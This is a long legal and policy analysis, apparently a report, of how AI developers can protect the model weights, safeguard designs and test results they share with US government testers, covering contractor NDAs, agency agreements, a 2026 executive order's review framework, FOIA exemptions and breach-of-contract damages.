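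The department's standard clause, long numbered 252.227-7025, also makes the company named on the data's restrictive marking a third-party beneficiary. If the support contractor leaks the data, the company can sue the contractor, even without a contract between them, and anyone who received the data from the contractor. This one clause solves most of the enforcement problem, and a civilian agency such as NIST could copy the idea for AI tests.

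The clause wouldn't cover every AI test, even among those run by the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. It protects technical data and software that carry the required markings, most of which suppliers deliver under defense contracts. A marked file might qualify, but a password or a tester's memory of a model's answers doesn't fit those categories well.

### A blanket rule for defense FFRDCs

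In 2017 the Defense Department began a test that let researchers at federally funded research and development centers see companies' data without a separate nondisclosure agreement for each owner. The fullest account is *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress.

Before the pilot, researchers typically signed an NDA with each company whose data they needed. This was manageable for a laboratory working with a few suppliers on one radar system, but unworkable for studies of large databases that held information from hundreds of companies. In one 2017 project, a Software Engineering Institute team sent about a hundred requests for permission and received no replies. The team noted that the companies had no incentive to answer.

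Section 235 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2017 created a three-year pilot that let Defense Department personnel share sensitive data with the department's federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), solely for work the centers did for the department. The pilot covered commercial and financial information, technical data and other material that the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise stop officials from disclosing. Researchers had to sign a single NDA specific to the pilot.

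The FFRDCs accepted other conditions in exchange:

- they and their researchers agreed to comply with ethics standards for government personnel, including the Trade Secrets Act;
- researchers could not disclose or use trade secrets or other nonpublic information without specific authorization;
- researchers had to disclose their financial interests, and the parent organization had to certify each year that it had reviewed the forms;
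- the FFRDC could not use the data for its other research or technology development.

A promise to comply with the Trade Secrets Act probably could not expose a researcher to prosecution under it, because Congress had not added FFRDC staff to the Act's list. The promise still had value as a contractual commitment. The ban on unauthorized use went further than the Act, and the last condition would be particularly helpful to an AI company because many FFRDCs do their own AI research.

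The protections that GAO lists don't include a right for the data's owner to sue. The FFRDC's parent had to report unlawful disclosures to three sets of officials, but not to the owner.

Six of the department's ten FFRDCs joined the pilot. By September 2019 they had enrolled 33 projects, about 1.5% of their total. Eleven dropped out because the researchers found they didn't need the data or didn't need the pilot's special authority to get it. Another 11 were complete, ten were still running and one was on hold. Researchers on completed projects thought the access had improved their work. For example, two groups used production data from large numbers of suppliers to study whether American factories could make enough munitions in a crisis. One group considered it essentially impossible to get individual NDAs with all of the suppliers.

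The four FFRDCs that stayed out of the pilot already had arrangements that worked for them. Lincoln Laboratory used a blanket NDA with its sponsor and sometimes signed tailored NDAs with companies. The Aerospace Corporation's FFRDC had a blanket NDA with an Air Force center, whose contracts required its main suppliers to share information directly with the FFRDC. The NSA-sponsored Center for Communications and Computing also had the access it needed. These arrangements may be better models for AI testing than the pilot, since a testing body works with a few developers at a time.

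The department was careless about checking the pilot's protections. All six participating FFRDCs had updated their agreements, but none of the agreements included the required instruction that researchers who help choose contractors report job offers from bidders. Each agreement also left out one of the officials who should hear about a leak. Only two parent organizations could produce the required certification on financial disclosures, and one of them did so only after receiving a draft of the audit. The office in charge of the pilot didn't know about these gaps until the auditors raised them.

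In the six projects the auditors examined closely, different people checked researchers' paperwork. Sometimes a sponsor collected the NDAs, and sometimes a database's managers checked the paperwork before giving access. In one case, an official who had requested the research told the database's staff that they could share data. Some researchers still couldn't get into databases because they lacked a government email address. This requirement was inconvenient but probably effective as a security measure.

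The pilot ended in December 2020. GAO later closed its two recommendations on data protection as "not implemented", because the department never added the missing details to the agreements and couldn't show that all the protections had been in place. The department asked FFRDCs and their sponsors about violations, and they reported none. That is mildly reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how often people leak, because the pilot had only 33 projects and no independent checks. In its follow-up notes, GAO treats the program as finished and mentions no successor.

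### Energy Department laboratories

Contractors run all but one of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, has federal employees.

The Department of Energy has posted the new FFRDC rule as *RFO Part 35 Model Text* (2025), but its laboratories' duties to outside companies come mostly from their operating contracts and project-specific agreements. How a developer's data reaches a laboratory affects which of these the developer can rely on.

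If the developer works with the laboratory directly, it can sign an agreement with the laboratory's contractor. This might be an NDA, a contract for work that the developer pays for, or a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which has secrecy rules set by statute. Each gives the developer a promise from the organization that employs the testers, which can then limit access to particular staff and make them follow the agreement.

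If the data arrives through another agency, such as CAISI, the developer may have no agreement with the laboratory. But the Energy Department's standard conflict-of-interest clause requires a contractor that receives proprietary data under its contract to follow any restrictions placed on that data. It also forbids the contractor from using unreleased information for private purposes without approval.

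This clause can bind the laboratory to whatever terms a developer negotiated with CAISSI without repeating them in the laboratory's contract, but only if someone tells the laboratory about those terms. If CAISSI sends over a set of successful attack prompts without mentioning that only named testers may read them, the laboratory has no such restriction to follow. The clause is a promise to the Energy Department, so a developer couldn't count on being able to enforce it.

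### Twenty evaluators and five developers

Suppose a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has 20 evaluators testing models from five developers for an agency. Whatever the secrecy rules, the agency needs an agreement with each developer and a contract with the FFRDC. The number of additional agreements depends on who must promise what to whom.

If each of 20 evaluators signs an NDA with each of 5 developers, they need 100 agreements. If instead the FFRDC signs one NDA with each developer, as section 9.505-4 would suggest, and each evaluator signs one with the FFRDC, the total falls to 25. Under a blanket rule like the Defense Department's, the agency and the FFRDC would sign one addendum to their agreement and each evaluator would sign one NDA, for a total of 21.

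| Arrangement | Additional agreements | If a sixth developer joins | If another evaluator joins | Whom the developer can sue for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each evaluator signs with each developer | 100 | 20 more | 5 more | The evaluator |
| The FFRDC signs with each developer, and each evaluator signs with the FFRDC | 25 | 1 more | 1 more | The FFRDC |
| Blanket rule | 21 | None | 1 more | Neither, unless the addendum gives it that right |

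The blanket rule requires far fewer agreements than a hundred separate NDAs, but only four fewer than the middle option. The Defense Department wanted the change because 300 suppliers would require 6,000 separate NDAs, compared with 320 agreements under the middle option and 21 under the blanket rule. But only a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. They also have a reason to answer the FFRDC's letters, because they have chosen to take part in the tests and want to know what the testers find.

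Avoiding four signatures does not seem worth losing the right to sue the FFRDC. The middle option also lets a developer refuse to deal with a particular FFRDC, perhaps because the FFRDC's parent university works closely with a competitor. If an agency still preferred a blanket rule, it could borrow the Defense Department's clause for support contractors and name the developers as third-party beneficiaries in the addendum. It would then need only 21 agreements, and each developer could enforce the FFRDC's promise directly.

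## Agreements between developers and US testing agencies

A developer has little say over an agency's terms with its contractors, but it can negotiate its own agreement with the agency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements with CAISI. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate arrangement for models with strong hacking skills, in which the NSA has a leading role. The government has published very little about how either arrangement protects developers' secrets.

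### The agreements with CAISSI

NIST announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on August 29, 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company has a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which sets out how two parties intend to work together. The MOUs let CAISSI receive major new models before and after their public release and do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. CAISSI also planned to work closely with UK AISI when advising the companies on safety, so some of what it learned was likely to reach British officials, whom the Trade Secrets Act doesn't cover.

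On May 5, 2026, NIST announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the government had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", so those two are still memoranda of understanding. NIST calls the three newer ones "agreements". They may well be memoranda too, since they build on the earlier partnerships, but NIST hasn't confirmed this.

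The legal form of an agreement affects what a developer can do after a leak. A memorandum can be a binding contract if its wording shows that both sides meant to be bound and the official who signed it had authority to commit the government. Many memoranda are only statements of intent. NIST's announcements don't include the texts of its memoranda, so outsiders can't tell whether they are binding. OpenAI probably wouldn't have handed over models without safeguards if it had only a statement of intent. The 2024 announcement describes each memorandum as establishing a "framework", which suggests that the detailed secrecy terms may be in separate NDAs or in agreements for particular tests.

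In its May 2026 announcement, NIST says "evaluators from across government" regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies, so people outside the Commerce Department might see a developer's material. If these evaluators include people from the Energy Department's laboratories, most of those people will be contractor staff. A developer would want its agreement with CAISI to require written secrecy terms for anyone from outside the Commerce Department who joins a test.

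The new agreements also support testing in classified environments, where networks are harder to break into and users need security clearances. But the developer may not be able to see what happens there, because its own engineers would also need clearances.

NIST has not disclosed who pays for a leak, how long the duty of secrecy lasts, or whether CAISI must delete a developer's files after a test. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the 2024 agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

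### What a CRADA would add

Title 15 of the U.S. Code sets some of the secrecy terms for a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), in which a federal laboratory and an outside party agree to carry out specified research or development. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and other resources, but not money. The definition excludes procurement contracts, so an agency can't use a CRADA to hire a testing company. A joint test of an unreleased model would probably qualify, because NIST is a federal laboratory and the developer would be contributing a model to research. CAISI has made a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software.

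The statute forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential business information that the government obtains from a developer through work under a CRADA. This prohibition has no time limit. It should also help prosecutors in Trade Secrets Act cases, who have to show that the employee who released the information knew the release was forbidden.

The prohibition offers less protection against disclosure by contractor staff, because it doesn't specify whom it binds and carries no penalty of its own. The developer would still need the contractor's promise of secrecy.

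CRADAs are most useful for protecting test results. If a NIST employee discovers a prompt that gets past Anthropic's classifiers, rules that protect information obtained from companies may not apply, because Anthropic never gave the prompt to the government. Under a CRADA, the laboratory's director may protect the prompt for up to five years, including from public records requests, if it would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had Anthropic supplied it.

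The five-year protection lasts longer than most AI models stay on the market. The agency can extend it to 30 years for information that may take that long to commercialize, such as nuclear technology, but information about a jailbreak is unlikely to qualify. The director "may" protect results but doesn't have to, so a developer should ask for a commitment in the agreement.

If a developer's employee invents something under a CRADA, the developer can keep ownership but normally has to give the government a free, irrevocable license to use the invention for government purposes. A company that expected to invent a better classifier during the test might prefer to do that work separately. The license requirement could be one reason to choose a memorandum instead, and the CRADA statute does not stop agencies from using other forms of agreement. Agencies must keep a record of every CRADA they sign,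 so NIST could easily confirm whether any of the May 2026 agreements is a CRADA.

### What the June 2026 order promises

Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing covered frontier models before release. NIST has only a consulting role.

Section 3(b)(ii) contains the promise of secrecy. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, it makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". The order doesn't define any of these terms, but their ordinary meanings suggest what each should protect against:

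- Confidentiality requirements keep the material within the group of people who need it for the review.
- Cybersecurity requirements protect against outsiders, such as foreign spies who break into an agency's network to steal the weights.
- Insider-risk requirements protect against people who have permission to use the model and abuse it. An agency might screen testers, limit their number or require two people to approve any copying.
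- Intellectual-property requirements stop the government or its contractors from claiming rights in the developer's technology, or from giving those rights to somebody else.
- Use requirements limit what the government may do with the model, even if nobody outside ever learns about it.
- Nondisclosure requirements forbid people to reveal what they learn. They overlap with confidentiality, but the drafters may have had signed NDAs in mind.

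Lawyers' summaries of the order tend to leave out the last two. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) and the WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, list only the first four. Leaving out "use" matters because a real restriction on use would fill the gap the Trade Secrets Act leaves.

Wilson Sonsini's lawyers write that the government has a copy of the model during the review period. The order doesn't require that, and a developer could argue that giving the government an account on the developer's own interface is enough.

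The time limit is also looser than it looks. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the public release may come later still. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order doesn't say what happens when the 30 days run out, including whether agencies must return or delete what they have received. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) adds that nobody has defined when the period starts or what would justify extending it.

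### Enforcing the order's promises

A developer can't rely on the order to enforce these protections in court, because Section 5(c) states that the order creates no enforceable right against the United States, its agencies, employees or agents, "or any other person". Executive orders commonly include such a clause. If the NSA stored a model on a badly protected server and hackers stole it, the developer couldn't sue the agency for ignoring the order's cybersecurity requirement. The phrase "any other person" is broad enough to rule out a similar claim against a contractor.

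Section 5(c) doesn't cancel rights that come from other sources. A developer with a binding NDA could still sue for breach, and trade secret law would still apply to a contractor. The developer therefore needs the order's six protections written into an agreement that the agency signs. It isn't publicly known whether the framework includes such an agreement.

A developer's ability to insist on good terms depends partly on whether it can refuse to take part. Section 3(c) of Trump's order states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's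 request.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The think tank often criticizes the administration, but its point about pressure is hard to dismiss. A company that has just seen the government shut down a rival's best product will hesitate to reject a review over a secrecy clause it dislikes.

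The largest developers have some influence over the terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the deadline. The companies know more than the government about how to protect model weights, and they had an obvious interest in asking for strict rules.

### What has leaked about the August framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. The next day, officials went over it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from reporters' unnamed sources, who had heard about the meetings.

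Axios' *Scoop* gives the fullest account of the agreements. It describes a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, though the framework apparently doesn't define those phrases clearly. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported the exemption.

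During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. The secure environment makes theft harder, while the logs help investigators find a leaker and may deter people who know they are being recorded. Logs are much less useful against a tester who tells a friend from memory how a safeguard works, because that tester had a legitimate reason to look at it.

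The sources also told Axios that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without making clear whose employees they meant. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took the phrase to refer to the developer's own staff, who might have to stop using the model while the government examined it. Such a rule would govern how companies use unreleased models and would do little to protect their secrets from the government. It seems more likely that the phrase means only certain government employees could use the model, because it comes just before the rules on storage and logs, and because the order calls for protection against insiders. But the wording is secondhand, and Nolan could be right.

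Officials from several parts of the administration would join the review, adding expertise but also more people and computer systems that could leak. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. It also expects that companies may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and internal safety tests.

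Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release. This suits developers worried about secrecy, because facts such as the launch date and the model's general ability will soon be public anyway, and the government doesn't see early versions that could reveal how the company trains its models. The weights of a closed model, however, stay just as valuable after launch.

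### What the leaks leave out

None of these accounts mentions contractor staff, FFRDCs, personal NDAs or whether a developer can object to a particular contractor. If the limit on "employees" refers to government testers and the framework uses the word strictly, it might keep contractor staff away from the models altogether, or it might restrict civil servants and have no rule for contractors.

They also don't mention a rule on copies of the weights. Storing a model in a high-security environment suggests that the government would sometimes hold a copy, but the developer might be able to run that environment itself. A log of who used a model won't necessarily show whether anyone copied it, so the developer would want a separate record of every copy, including backups.

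Deletion is also missing. A 30-day limit on access protects a developer only if the government can no longer use the model afterward. If an agency holds the weights, the developer has to trust it to delete every copy or get some proof that it has.

The accounts also do not mention the use of models for purposes other than testing, although the order calls for requirements on use. This may be the most serious omission, because some of the agencies involved want powerful models for their own work. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, which Trump issued three days after the order, tells national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that finds a model unusually good at hacking during testing has an obvious reason to want to keep using it.

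These terms may exist in parts of the framework that haven't leaked, since the people who spoke to reporters probably cared more about which models the government would review than about deletion clauses. A company that wasn't at the meetings can't check whether the terms exist.

### Whether the framework should be secret

The order classifies the tests that measure a model's hacking skills, but it doesn't classify the framework. A White House official told Axios that the government had no plans to broadcast a document just because it was unclassified, which doesn't explain why the framework should be secret. Forlini noted that it was unclear whether the administration was worried about national security, wanted to avoid outside input or had some other motive.

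There are stronger reasons to keep the framework secret than the one the official gave. A document describing where agencies store unreleased models, who can use them and how the logs work would be useful to a spy. Publishing detailed thresholds might help a developer train a model to score just below them. Officials can also revise an unpublished framework quickly, which helps when models change every few months. Developers might speak more openly about weaknesses in their security if their comments on the draft stay private.

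These arguments justify withholding some details but not the whole framework. De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some of its tests and compares the framework with export controls. For decades, the government has published the technical thresholds for those controls, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She argues that it could do the same for AI by publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the possible outcomes and yearly statistics.

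The government already publishes rules for protecting other sensitive technology, such as the Defense Department's clause on what support contractors may do with a weapons maker's designs. Reading that clause doesn't help anyone steal the designs. A secrecy term such as "agencies must delete the weights within ten days" would be equally safe to publish. Publication would also let outsiders check whether agencies follow the rules. GAO found missing protections in the Defense Department's FFRDC pilot by comparing the agreements with requirements in a public law.

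Other critics are more concerned about fairness and accountability. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would get the framework's details. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that this favors large companies and reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. A small developer that can't read the terms can't decide whether to trust the government with its first powerful model, while its larger competitors have already discussed those terms with officials.

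In the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, Aya Ibrahim objects that the public can't judge the quality of the tests or see who is shaping the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, made a similar objection in a post that Nolan quoted, saying that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, complained of a secret licensing regime.

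The critics have the stronger argument, at least about the secrecy terms. Developers would lose little if the public learned how the government has promised to protect their models, and developers without an invitation would gain a lot.

### Changes since October 2026

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including who had access to the text and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a British newspaper had reported two days earlier that the administration no longer objected to developers giving UK AISI new models before release. A lawsuit now seeks the framework's records.

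In November, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISSI staff were reporting informally to a White House office. The report raised concerns about CAISSI's independence, but the change could also affect confidentiality. A developer that signed an agreement with a standards agency may not have expected White House staff to learn the results or ask for the files behind them. The Trade Secrets Act should cover White House staff who are federal employees, but the agreements determine whether CAISSI may give them a developer's material. An informal arrangement also makes it harder for a developer to find out who has seen which material.

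In the most recent change, on December 3, the White House published deadlines it had agreed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. Each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of January, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and none of them deals with how government testers handle a developer's secrets.

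A developer that hires a private auditor will normally sign a contract with it. The developer can choose the firm, write the confidentiality terms and sue if the firm breaks them. It may therefore have stronger legal recourse against a private auditor than against a government agency with which it has only a memorandum.

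## Public records requests and lawsuits after a disclosure

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request a federal agency's records, so an agency may have to release a developer's documents. Documents can also get out unlawfully, through a leak or a mistake, and the developer then has to find someone it can sue. A developer can reduce both risks before a test begins, mostly by getting the right promises in writing.

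### What counts as confidential

FOIA requires agencies to release records on request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a person or company.

The leading case on the word "confidential" began when the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in food stamps every year from 2005 to 2010. The department released the stores' names and addresses but withheld the amounts. Under a test that many courts had borrowed from a 1974 decision, it could withhold them only if their release was likely to cause "substantial" competitive harm. After a two-day trial, the judge found that the figures would help rival stores somewhat, but not enough to meet the test. The department decided not to appeal, but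 it told the stores about the ruling, and their trade association took over the case.

The association won in the Supreme Court. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, Justice Gorsuch (2019) wrote for the majority that the harm test had no basis in the statute. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It didn't decide whether information loses its protection if the government gives no such assurance.

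A developer that keeps its weights and safeguard designs to itself clearly treats them as private. It should also get an assurance of secrecy from the agency, because of the question Gorsuch left open. Even a memorandum that no court would enforce as a contract could help, since it shows that the government gave that assurance.

Developers who take part in tests voluntarily have another argument. The federal appeals court in Washington, where anyone may file a FOIA suit, has since 1992 protected voluntarily supplied information if the company wouldn't normally release it to the public. Gorsuch cited the 1992 decision with approval.

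Congress has brought back part of the harm test. Since 2016, an agency has been able to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York decided that under Exemption 4 the harm must be to the company's commercial or financial interests. An AI developer could easily show such harm from the release of its training methods, but might find it harder to do so for an old launch schedule.

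Exemption 4 also does not cover what the government's own testers discover, such as a jailbreak. Other exemptions might protect such findings, for example if the government classifies them, but none of those exemptions was written to protect developers' interests.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) helps with this problem, because Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold information that another statute protects from disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the CRADA statute because of court decisions from 1996 and 2002. For information that the company supplies, the statute uses the definition in Exemption 4, so the main added protection is that the agency can't choose to release it. The statute adds more protection for test results, which the laboratory can keep secret for up to five years. A memorandum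 can't provide the same protection, because an agency can't override FOIA by agreement.

### Suing to block a release

An agency that thinks it may have to release a company's confidential documents must usually warn the company first. President Reagan ordered this in 1987, in Executive Order 12600, and the Commerce Department's regulations have similar rules. The company gets a reasonable time to object. If the agency rejects the objection, it must explain why in writing and give the company time to go to court before it releases the documents. Companies can also label documents as confidential when they submit them, which is useful because the official who handles a FOIA request may know nothing about AI and could miss a sensitive file.

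The procedure may be less settled at newer agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), a White House office that holds records about the August framework, did not propose its FOIA regulations until March 2026, in *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act* (2026).

A company's right to sue comes from *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to give the Defense Department reports on its workforce and its plans for hiring women and minorities. When outsiders requested the reports, the department decided to release them, and Chrysler sued to stop it.

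The Supreme Court rejected Chrysler's two most direct arguments, holding that FOIA's exemptions allow agencies to withhold records but don't require them to, and that the Trade Secrets Act, as a criminal law, doesn't let companies sue. But it held that Chrysler could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "not in accordance with law", including a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act. The government argued that Labor Department regulations authorized the release. The Court disagreed because Congress had never given the department the power to make such regulations, and it sent the case back to the lower court.

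The appeals court in Washington later strengthened this route. In *CNA Financial v. Donovan* (1987), it concluded that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything that Exemption 4 covers. An agency therefore can't release material within Exemption 4 unless some other law authorizes it. Although prosecutors almost never use the Act, which is a criminal statute, it gives developers a strong argument in civil court.

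In these lawsuits, a developer can stop a release but can't recover damages. The judge normally looks only at the agency's file and asks whether its decision was reasonable, so the developer needs to make its best arguments when it first objects. If the agency refuses a request and the requester sues, the developer can ask to join the case. The grocers' experience suggests it should, since an agency may stop defending its refusal after losing once in court.

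### Records that a contractor holds

FOIA applies to agency records, which may or may not include a contractor's files. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), a group of doctors wanted the raw data from a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The university researchers who ran the study had kept the data. The government had a right to obtain it but never had, and the Supreme Court held that FOIA didn't apply.

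A contractor's records can count as agency records under FOIA when the agency directs the work closely. In *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996), the appeals court in Washington treated survey data held by a contractor as agency records because the agency had so much control over how the contractor collected and used the data. Congress has also extended FOIA to records that a contractor stores for an agency as part of managing the agency's files.

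A contractor that tests models under CAISSI's supervision is more like the one in *Burka*, so its transcripts and scores are probably agency records. A national laboratory that does its own research under a direct agreement with a developer is more like the diabetes researchers, so its records are less likely to be agency records. This difference matters less than it seems to, because Exemption 4 can protect confidential information wherever the record is held. But if the contractor is a state university, the state's public records law could apply to its files, and that law may protect trade secrets less.

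A developer can avoid part of the problem by keeping the model on its own servers, because requesters cannot get weights from an agency that never obtained them.

### The Protect Democracy lawsuit

The first big FOIA dispute over model testing is about the government's secrets more than the developers'. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works against authoritarian government, made the request in *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), dated August 7. It asked for the full text of the White House's August framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the framework. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government set up under the same executive order.

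On September 1, Protect Democracy sued four agencies in the federal court in Washington: ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group says it wants the rules for taking part and for deciding who gets early access to a model, not classified information such as the benchmarks. It argues that companies release new models every few weeks or months, so records that arrive on FOIA's usual timetable would already be out of date. In a proposed order, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to make the agencies finish searching by September 15 and produce the records by September 30.

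NIST and the NSA aren't defendants. Even complete success probably wouldn't reveal what CAISSI has promised to developers in its own agreements.

The science office responded quickly with 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly everything of interest. He learned almost nothing except the names of two officials involved in the discussions. On September 15, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation, documents naming the "trusted partners" that could use models early, and records of the legal authority for both programs.

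On October 30, ONCD wrote on behalf of all four agencies that it would release none of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. Such an agreement may commit the government only to searching for records and justifying any refusal. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its accompanying index, which covers 30 records totaling 60 pages.

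| Records | Pages | Exemptions the government claims |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31 | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1, for properly classified information, is the government's strongest claim if it applies, because judges seldom second-guess officials on national security. But the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it afterwards. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, an agency can classify a document even after somebody has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. The letter says that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, which doesn't quite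 match any of the order's levels: "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage".

For Exemption 3, the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. A list of weaknesses supplied by a developer might qualify, but the Act is an odd basis for withholding a framework that officials wrote themselves, unless the framework contains information that companies supplied.

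Exemption 5 covers internal government documents that the government could withhold in an ordinary lawsuit, such as legal advice and deliberations before a decision. The draft order is a typical example, but the framework isn't, because officials had finished it and reviewed it with several companies. The government also claims the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. But in *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a judge in the same court refused to apply that privilege to a presidential directive that had been circulated well beyond the president's advisers.

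The Exemption 4 claim matters most to developers. The government says it derived the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave to ONCD. Customer lists are a classic example of what this exemption covers, and the 1965 Senate report that Gorsuch quoted mentions them. Protect Democracy could argue that the final choice of partners was the government's own decision, not information a company supplied. Even so, the episode should reassure developers that officials will use Exemption 4 to protect what they hand over.

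The only record that the government cites in the index on legal authority is the draft executive order, which suggests that no statute specifically authorizes the framework. Under *Chrysler*, an agency needs authority from Congress before its own rules can make a disclosure "authorized by law". The framework alone probably wouldn't protect officials from the Trade Secrets Act if they passed one developer's material to a trusted partner without the developer's consent.

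Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

### Breach of contract

These protections don't help once a secret has been disclosed. A company can sue the federal government for money only where Congress has consented. As Cohen explains, different statutes cover different kinds of claim. The Tucker Act lets companies sue over broken contracts and property the government has taken, and the Federal Tort Claims Act covers wrongful acts by government employees.

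Spectrum Sciences, a Florida company, has shown that a contract claim can succeed. The Air Force assembled bombs on a conveyor from the 1970s that was designed for 500-pound bombs and struggled with guided ones weighing 2,800 pounds or more. In 2000 Spectrum spent its own money on a better version. Its engineer worked out how to raise the lifting frame's capacity from 4,000 to 6,000 pounds, and the company improved the hoists, brakes and lights. Spectrum hoped to become the Air Force's main supplier, and it signed a CRADA that October to test and refine the design with the Air Force.

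The Air Force then gave Spectrum's information to people who weren't entitled to it, including competitors, one of which won the contract for the new conveyor. In *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Inc. v. The United States* (2008), Judge Allegra found that the Air Force had repeatedly broken the agreement. He rejected the government's argument, based on a website, that the information was already generally available.

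The court then had to put a price on a secret that nobody had ever sold. According to Seyfarth's *Court of Federal Claims Details How to Compute Damages for Misappropriation*, it asked what a willing buyer would have paid for the information just before the breach. The calculation amounts to

$$V = N \times P \times m \times (1 - r)$$

where $N$ is the number of conveyors that the Air Force expected to buy, $P$ is Spectrum's bid price, $m$ is a reasonable profit margin and $r$ is a discount for the risk that the profits would never arrive. With invented numbers, 100 conveyors at $100,000 each and a 10% margin would bring a profit of $1 million. A buyer who wanted 30% off for the risk would pay $700,000.

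This method suits a product that one customer plans to buy in known quantities. An AI developer doesn't sell its classifier designs, so it would have to estimate how much business it lost when a rival's safeguards caught up. Model weights are easier to value because the model earns money, but the court would need a forecast of how long customers would keep paying for it. The case was also slow. Spectrum sued in 2004 and got its decision on damages in 2011, and AI models would go through several generations in that much time.

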